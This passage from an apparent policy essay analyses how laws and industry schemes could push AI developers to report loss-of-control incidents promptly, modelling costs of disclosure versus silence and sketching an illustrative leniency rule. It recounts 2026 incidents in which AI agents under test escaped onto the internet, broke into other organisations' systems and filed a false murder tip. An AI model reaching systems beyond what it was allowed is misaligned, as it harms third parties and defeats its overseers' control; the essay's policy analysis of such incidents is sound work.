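When a developer holds the only records of an incident, its staff are often the most likely source of a leak. Protecting them from retaliation makes detection more likely and doesn't require inspectors.

Suppose 20 employees know about an undisclosed incident and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it to the authorities within a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 18 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰). If legal protection doubles each person's chance to 2 per cent, the chance of at least one report rises to 33 per cent. In the earlier cost model, disclosing on day 0 cost less than staying silent once the detection probability passed 29 per cent, so the protection would be enough to change the company's decision on day 0. It would not be enough on day 30, because the threshold had risen to 55 per cent by then.

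The result depends on how many of the 20 the law protects. SB 53's protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", and Illinois's *Public Act 104-0538* uses nearly the same words. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who was eligible. If five of the 20 fit the description and the rest keep their 1 per cent chance, the combined chance is only 22 per cent, and silence still carries the smaller expected loss.

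SB 53 gives substantial help to the employees it does cover. If an employee shows that reporting probably contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The court can make the developer pay the employee's legal fees. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give anyone who uses it monthly updates, and share the reports with directors and officers at least quarterly. OpenAI's leaders might have learned from a quarterly report by August what one of their teams had seen in May. That would have been too late to prevent the breach, but it would have made it harder for them to say that they had not known.

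The narrow definition of a critical safety incident also limits whistleblower protection. SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. If the developer had no duty to report the Hugging Face breach, keeping quiet about it was not a violation. An employee who revealed it would then have had to argue that it showed such a danger, which is the same uncertain judgement that let the company stay silent. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations, but they would face a similar difficulty.

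OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is broader than the statute. It covers contractors and interns as well as employees, applies to any good-faith concern about harm from the company's AI, and lets people report to an outside authority without telling OpenAI first. It also mentions the California attorney general's hotline. However, the policy treats unauthorised leaks to the media as misconduct, and it was people speaking to Reuters who revealed that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki.

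The policy also handles safety concerns more loosely than misconduct. The compliance team checks whether the right people made a decision with enough information, and does not consider this a formal investigation. If an employee complains that executives are hiding an incident, the team could correctly reply that the executives considered the matter and decided not to disclose it.

### Attempts to change SB 53

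On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as the first major developer to call for changes. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models for potentially serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development.

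Some suspected that OpenAI's request for regulation also served its own interests. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, interviewed Darren Kimura, a chief executive who thought that large companies could absorb the cost of such rules more easily than their competitors. OpenAI had already paid for much of the work the rules would require, which it said had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The public request, made a month after the breach, could also reassure officials and investors.

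The suspicion is reasonable, but monitoring models during training would address the failure that allowed the breach, whoever suggested it. The harm to competition would depend on how lawmakers draft the new duties. Much of SB 53 applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million. If lawmakers kept that limit, the cost would fall mainly on rivals such as Google and Meta, which can afford it.

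The incidents that OpenAI left out are more troubling. The company defined a potentially serious incident as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition covers the Hugging Face breach but not the wiki posts, because the wiki was open to everyone and held no secrets. If Reuters' sources are right, OpenAI officials may already have known about the posts when the company published the definition. That doesn't prove they chose the wording to exclude the posts, since anyone writing a rule that month would have had Hugging Face in mind. But it does give lawmakers a good reason not to let a developer define which of its own incidents count.

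Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047, the stronger bill he vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required reports within 72 hours and would have covered a model acting on its own, even without deception. But it would have required a report only if the incident had demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument for not reporting.

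OpenAI made its request ten days before the legislature's last day for passing bills in 2026, which left almost no time for an amendment. Leathley (2026) reported in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* that lawmakers questioned AI executives at a hearing in October and called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards. The gap apparently remained on 10 November, when Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Trust but Verify* that California would need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

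SB 53's procedure for updating its definitions will not close this gap, because it does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer.

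## Proposals to protect AI developers that report early

Current AI law gives a developer almost no reward for reporting a loss of control early. Researchers, companies and legislators have proposed ways to get more reports, but very few of their proposals would reduce the penalties for a developer that reports. Most would protect outsiders who find faults, require developers to report, or keep the reports confidential.

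### Safe harbours for outsiders

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent auditors to check developers' safety claims using unpublished company information. An auditor is usually much poorer than the developer, and may fear a lawsuit if a critical audit lowers the developer's share price. Outside researchers also risk losing their accounts, because testing a model for dangerous behaviour can break its terms of use. The proposed safe harbour would protect both groups from lawsuits and account suspensions.

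To qualify for protection, auditors and researchers would have to test in good faith under rules they had disclosed, report their findings responsibly, and neither take nor misuse sensitive information. If a company disputed that they had met these conditions, the auditors or researchers would have to show that they had. Developers could promise much of this protection in their contracts without waiting for a law. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) had already proposed similar protection for outside researchers, along with a standard form for reporting flaws.

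Neither proposal would reduce the penalty for a developer that reports itself, but both could make it riskier for a developer to stay silent. Irregular left it to each of its four clients to tell the public about the break-ins during its tests. A tester with legal protection could speak more freely, although its clients could still switch to a more discreet competitor.

### Orders to report

In *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, Ortega (2025) proposes that developers decide in advance what counts as an incident. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. One claim might be that the model cannot help an amateur attack the electricity grid. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would be an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government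 agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could then coordinate an emergency response, investigate the cause and order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

This test is easier to apply than the state laws' questions about deception and catastrophe. If OpenAI had claimed in writing that agents in its tests could not reach the internet, what one of its teams saw in late May would have contradicted that claim, regardless of the agents' motives. But Ortega's system covers only models that the public can use, and an unreleased prototype was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write such cases for internal models too.

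A developer would gain nothing by reporting under this system, and would invite an investigation. It would also have a reason to claim as little as possible, since an event cannot weaken a claim the developer never made. Ortega acknowledges the problem and suggests the agency could review each case before release and require some broad claims.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a similar proposal from July, would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once they knew enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. The bill's definition of such an incident includes any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody is hurt, so it would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach. The reports would be confidential, but state attorneys general could opt in to receive them and could then sue over violations. The bill's reporting section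 does not reduce penalties for developers that report early.

Under the bill, a violation could cost up to $1 million, and each day it continued would count as another violation. In the earlier cost model, disclosure on day 30 costs $30 million, and silence costs $16.5 million on average. A developer 27 days late could owe another $27 million. If reporting stopped the count, disclosure would then cost $57 million, and silence would cost an average of 0.3 × ($55 million + $27 million), or $24.6 million. The daily fine would therefore widen the gap between the cost of disclosure and the cost of silence, as other lateness fines do.

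Unlike a single fine for lateness, though, a daily fine keeps growing while the developer says nothing. Disclosure would be cheaper if the developer expected any discovery to come more than 108 days later. This favours daily fines, but only if courts impose close to the maximum and managers worry about being caught in four months' time.

### Confidentiality in place of a pardon

*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposes that Congress set up a voluntary reporting hub. It would probably be at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards and cannot punish anyone. The reporting form would require very little detail but allow a lot. A contributor could reveal its identity only to the hub's staff, and might get earlier or fuller access to the hub's data in return for reporting.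 The hub would cost an estimated $10 million to $25 million a year.

The idea of a national AI incident database has wide support. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reports that the Future Society, a nonprofit, called in December 2025 for one to which companies could report. NIST would also host the anonymised database in Trout and colleagues' insurance plan.

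Croxton and colleagues expect companies to participate partly because reporting "earns companies favor with enforcement agencies". But they would let the hub's staff share incidents with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, while taking unspecified steps to "minimize retribution". The aviation regulator's promise not to use pilots' reports against them is firmer. After the Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, a developer's lawyers would probably want a similar promise in the statute before sending the hub anything embarrassing.

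In August 2026 the technology industry proposed its own version. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) introduced the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped draft. Members would report incidents and near misses confidentially, and SAFE would look for recurring failures and recommend remedies. It is meant to focus on learning "rather than blame", and members would keep their existing legal duties.

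According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), SAFE's draft rules would require members to report any case in which an AI entered another organisation's system without permission, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected a problem. Members would have to notify affected organisations as soon as possible, send SAFE a first report within four business days, and publish a preliminary account within 30 days "when appropriate". They would also have to preserve the agent's instructions, actions and login details. Thinking that a target was simulated would not excuse a member from reporting, so the rule would cover the break-ins during Irregular's tests.

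SAFE has no formal safe harbour. A private agreement to keep reports confidential would not stop a state from subpoenaing a member, and the records SAFE tells members to preserve would help anyone suing them. Its backers are relying on security teams' habit of sharing information about threats. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios there had been "very little pushback". But Cybersecurity Dive pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic did not belong to the alliance behind SAFE, and by then both had disclosed that their models had broken into other companies.

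### How close anyone comes to amnesty

Gailmard and colleagues propose the closest thing to an amnesty, an adverse-event system that would spare developers from punishment if they reported promptly and had not been wilfully negligent. Another proposal would offer amnesty to an escaped AI if it agreed to obey the law, but this would not change its developer's obligations.

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would limit AI developers' liability for "critical harms" whether or not they report incidents. These harms include at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage (Tech Newsday, *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*, April 2026). A developer would qualify if it published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It could publish these reports without telling anyone about a particular loss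 of control. None of the year's known incidents came close to the bill's threshold for harm.

OpenAI supported that bill but has not publicly asked for an amnesty. Its June blueprint for federal law calls for liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour. In September it asked Congress to require incident reporting and prompt written notice whenever a model gets around security controls, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. These positions are compatible if OpenAI thinks developers should have to earn protection, but it has not suggested that they could earn it by reporting early.

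### Objections and replies

**Victims could lose their right to compensation.** The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, has drafted a model bill that takes the opposite approach to leniency. Developers would be strictly liable, which generally means that victims don't have to prove carelessness. The bill would also ban contracts that waive liability. Victims would have six years to sue from the day they discovered the injury, so a developer could not escape a claim by keeping quiet until the time limit had passed.

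*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a detailed analysis of OpenAI's blueprint, argues that liability is needed to give a developer's other duties consequences. Brundage and colleagues share some of this concern even about auditors, and want to avoid a gap in which neither the auditor nor the developer is liable for harm. If the law had protected Irregular and a separate amnesty had protected its clients, the organisations that the clients' models broke into might have had nobody to sue.

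A regulator can avoid this by waiving only its own fine, but leniency then does less to encourage reporting once the victims' losses have grown. Strict liability has a similar drawback. It gives developers a stronger reason to prevent incidents, but makes it more expensive to admit the incidents they fail to prevent.

**Waiving fines could weaken the incentive to prevent incidents.** In the cost model, a waiver reduces the cost of an incident disclosed on day 0 from 10 to 4. Suppose a developer is certain to have an incident unless it buys a safeguard for 5. It would buy the safeguard if it expected to pay the fine, but not if it expected a waiver. The regulator could restore the incentive by charging the developer the 5 it saved, as American environmental officials can do with polluters.

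Gailmard and colleagues would instead exclude wilful negligence from protection, but a developer that has just found an incident may not know whether a court would call its testing negligent. The more behaviour a rule excludes, the less a company can rely on it when deciding whether to report. Such uncertainty was one reason the first American leniency programme for cartels failed.

**The public could stay uninformed.** In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official who once reported his own mistake to NASA, complains that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA. Companies would run it, and governments could only observe. Accascina worries that members would start treating embarrassment as a safety reason for withholding information. Arnold and Llerena say that public discussion by outside experts greatly improved the analysis of the Hugging Face breach.

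Accascina proposes keeping reports confidential and publishing their lessons, with narrow exceptions that expire and that someone outside the company can review. This works well for a common fault, such as a test machine with an open internet connection. Customers would not learn which developer kept making the same mistake, so a regulator would need the power to name repeat offenders.

**Companies could report too much.** A developer that earns protection by reporting has a reason to report everything. Croxton and colleagues would accept this because they want to collect a broad range of incidents. Ortega prefers a narrower definition so that officials don't spend too much time on false alarms. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, which would also avoid penalising companies that look hard for incidents. This is probably the best way to handle minor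 incidents, but combined reports arrive too late for people who need to act quickly, for example by changing a password.

Justin Philip Flores, commenting on Accascina's essay, objected that air traffic controllers can see a plane in the wrong place even if its pilot doesn't report it, but nobody outside an AI developer has a comparable view. He also doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after the summer's disclosures. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none exists. That is true, but it doesn't explain why a developer would report an incident that nobody else has noticed.

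### An illustrative rule

The following rule is an illustration that combines parts of the systems described so far. Nobody has proposed it in this form.

1. **Marker.** A developer sends a regulator a short notice within 24 hours of anyone working for it, including a contractor, having reason to suspect that a model has reached a system it was not supposed to reach. The developer sends the same notice to any victim it can identify.
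2. **Fuller report.** The developer explains what happened within 14 days, and sends updates until it has finished investigating. Attempts that its safeguards blocked go into a quarterly count.
3. **Waiver.** The regulator waives the whole fine if the marker is on time. The share it waives then falls steadily to a quarter by day 30 and stays there, however late the report.
4. **Compensation.** Victims keep every right to sue.
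5. **Concealment.** A developer that deliberately conceals an incident, by deleting records, lying or ordering staff to keep quiet, gets no waiver. If it knowingly says nothing and the incident comes out anyway, it pays an extra penalty.

The fifth part has to treat active deception differently from silence. If developers lost the waiver for knowingly staying silent, every developer that had hesitated for a week would lose it, and the sliding scale would apply to hardly anyone. Silence still carries the extra penalty, but only for a developer that waits to be found out.

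The law would also have to specify that a developer can earn the waiver with a report it was required to send. Otherwise prosecutors might treat the report as involuntary, as the Justice Department normally does. The waiver would need to bind every authority that could fine the developer for the same incident. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a state attorney general could read a developer's report and then sue the developer for sending it late.

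### Testing the rule on the invented figures

The rule works easily on day 0, when disclosure costs the developer 4 after the regulator waives the fine of 6, and silence costs 10.5. Notifying the victim also helps the developer, because the victim can then stop the harm. If the victim does so on day 2, the damage has grown by only about 1.3, and the developer pays about 5.3 in all.

By day 30, disclosing the same incident costs the developer 30, and the fine is still only 6 of that. Even if the regulator waived the whole fine, disclosure would cost 24 and silence 16.5, so leniency alone is not enough. The remaining 7.5 could come from the victims' compensation, which the rule forbids, or from taxpayers, who would probably object.

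The table shows what else would have to change before a developer would lose less by disclosing on day 30 than by hiding the incident. The starting values are a 30 per cent chance of discovery and a penalty of 25 for hiding the incident, and each of the last two columns changes one of these while keeping the other fixed.

| Share of the fine waived | Cost of disclosing | Chance of discovery needed | Or penalty for hiding needed |
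|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | Above 55% | Above 70 |
| A quarter | 28.5 | Above 52% | Above 65 |
| All | 24 | Above 44% | Above 50 |

If the regulator waived the whole fine, one additional check could raise the chance of discovery enough to make late disclosure worthwhile. An outside auditor with an independent one-in-five chance of finding the incident would raise the combined chance from 30 to 44 per cent, or 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), which is just enough. The safe harbour for auditors could therefore encourage late disclosure more than a waiver for developers alone. Raising the penalty for hiding the incident from 25 to just over 50 would have the same effect, but only if prosecutors could prove that the developer knew about it.

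On these figures, a waiver that shrinks quickly can also discourage late disclosure. If the chance of discovery is 50 per cent, staying silent on day 30 has an expected cost of 27.5. Disclosing would cost 24 if the regulator still waived the whole fine, so a developer would disclose. But if the regulator waived only a quarter of the fine, disclosing would cost 28.5 and the developer would stay silent. The prospect of a smaller waiver does encourage developers to disclose earlier, but the victims' growing losses already give them a reason to hurry, so the waiver could shrink more slowly than the rule provides.

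A developer that first learns of an incident a month after it happened can still send its marker on time and get the full waiver. But staying silent is still less burdensome, so the rule has to rely on conscience or fear of discovery to get the developer to report.

### What the rule would have changed in 2026

The table shows the 24-hour deadline applied to some of the year's incidents, assuming that staff recognised what they were seeing and obeyed the rule.

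| Incident | Marker due | What happened | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet, late May | By about 1 June | OpenAI told Hugging Face of its role on 20 July | About seven weeks |
| Anthropic's three intrusions, found by 24 July | 25 July | Anthropic began telling victims on 27 July | Two days |
| Google's three intrusions, which it learned of in late July | By about 1 August | Google told the victims on a date it has not given | Unknown |
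| Anthropic's false murder tip, found on 28 September | 29 September | Anthropic told the police on 7 October | Eight days |

The gain at OpenAI looks large, but it is the least certain, because a regulator might have done nothing with the first marker. A second marker, after the alert of 27 June, would have made inaction harder to justify. Staff expected hacking during a hacking test, so to get that second marker, the rule would have had to make it automatic once agents left their assigned part of the network. A bigger waiver would not have changed the staff's decision, because they were not considering a fine.

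The waiver would have done little for Anthropic either, since it came forward within days without one. For Google, the main change would have been a dated notice to a regulator and the three companies. Because markers are confidential, Senator Blunt Rochester could still have written to Meta on 7 August about three developers, but an official would have known about a fourth.

OpenAI apparently did know about the wiki posts and hesitated to report them. If Reuters' sources are right about when officials knew, a marker would have been due by August at the latest. Sending a few lines to a regulator would have been much less embarrassing than making an announcement during the Hugging Face crisis, and the wiki's moderator would have learned who was filling the site with notes. The moderator could then have gone to the press, so the report would still have carried some risk. OpenAI would also have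 found it harder to decline to tell Congress about similar cases once a regulator had one on file.

More cases may have gone unreported at the time. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* gives two examples of the risk of underreporting: a May incident involving RubyGems, which distributes shared code, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Both came to light after the Hugging Face breach. If the developers responsible had suspected anything then, a regulator could have had several markers about escaping agents before July, and a reason to ask every developer to check its tests.

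The rule would not have revealed Anthropic's January intrusion sooner, or shortened the 72 days before the company found the false tip, unless the law had also required the company to search its records more often.
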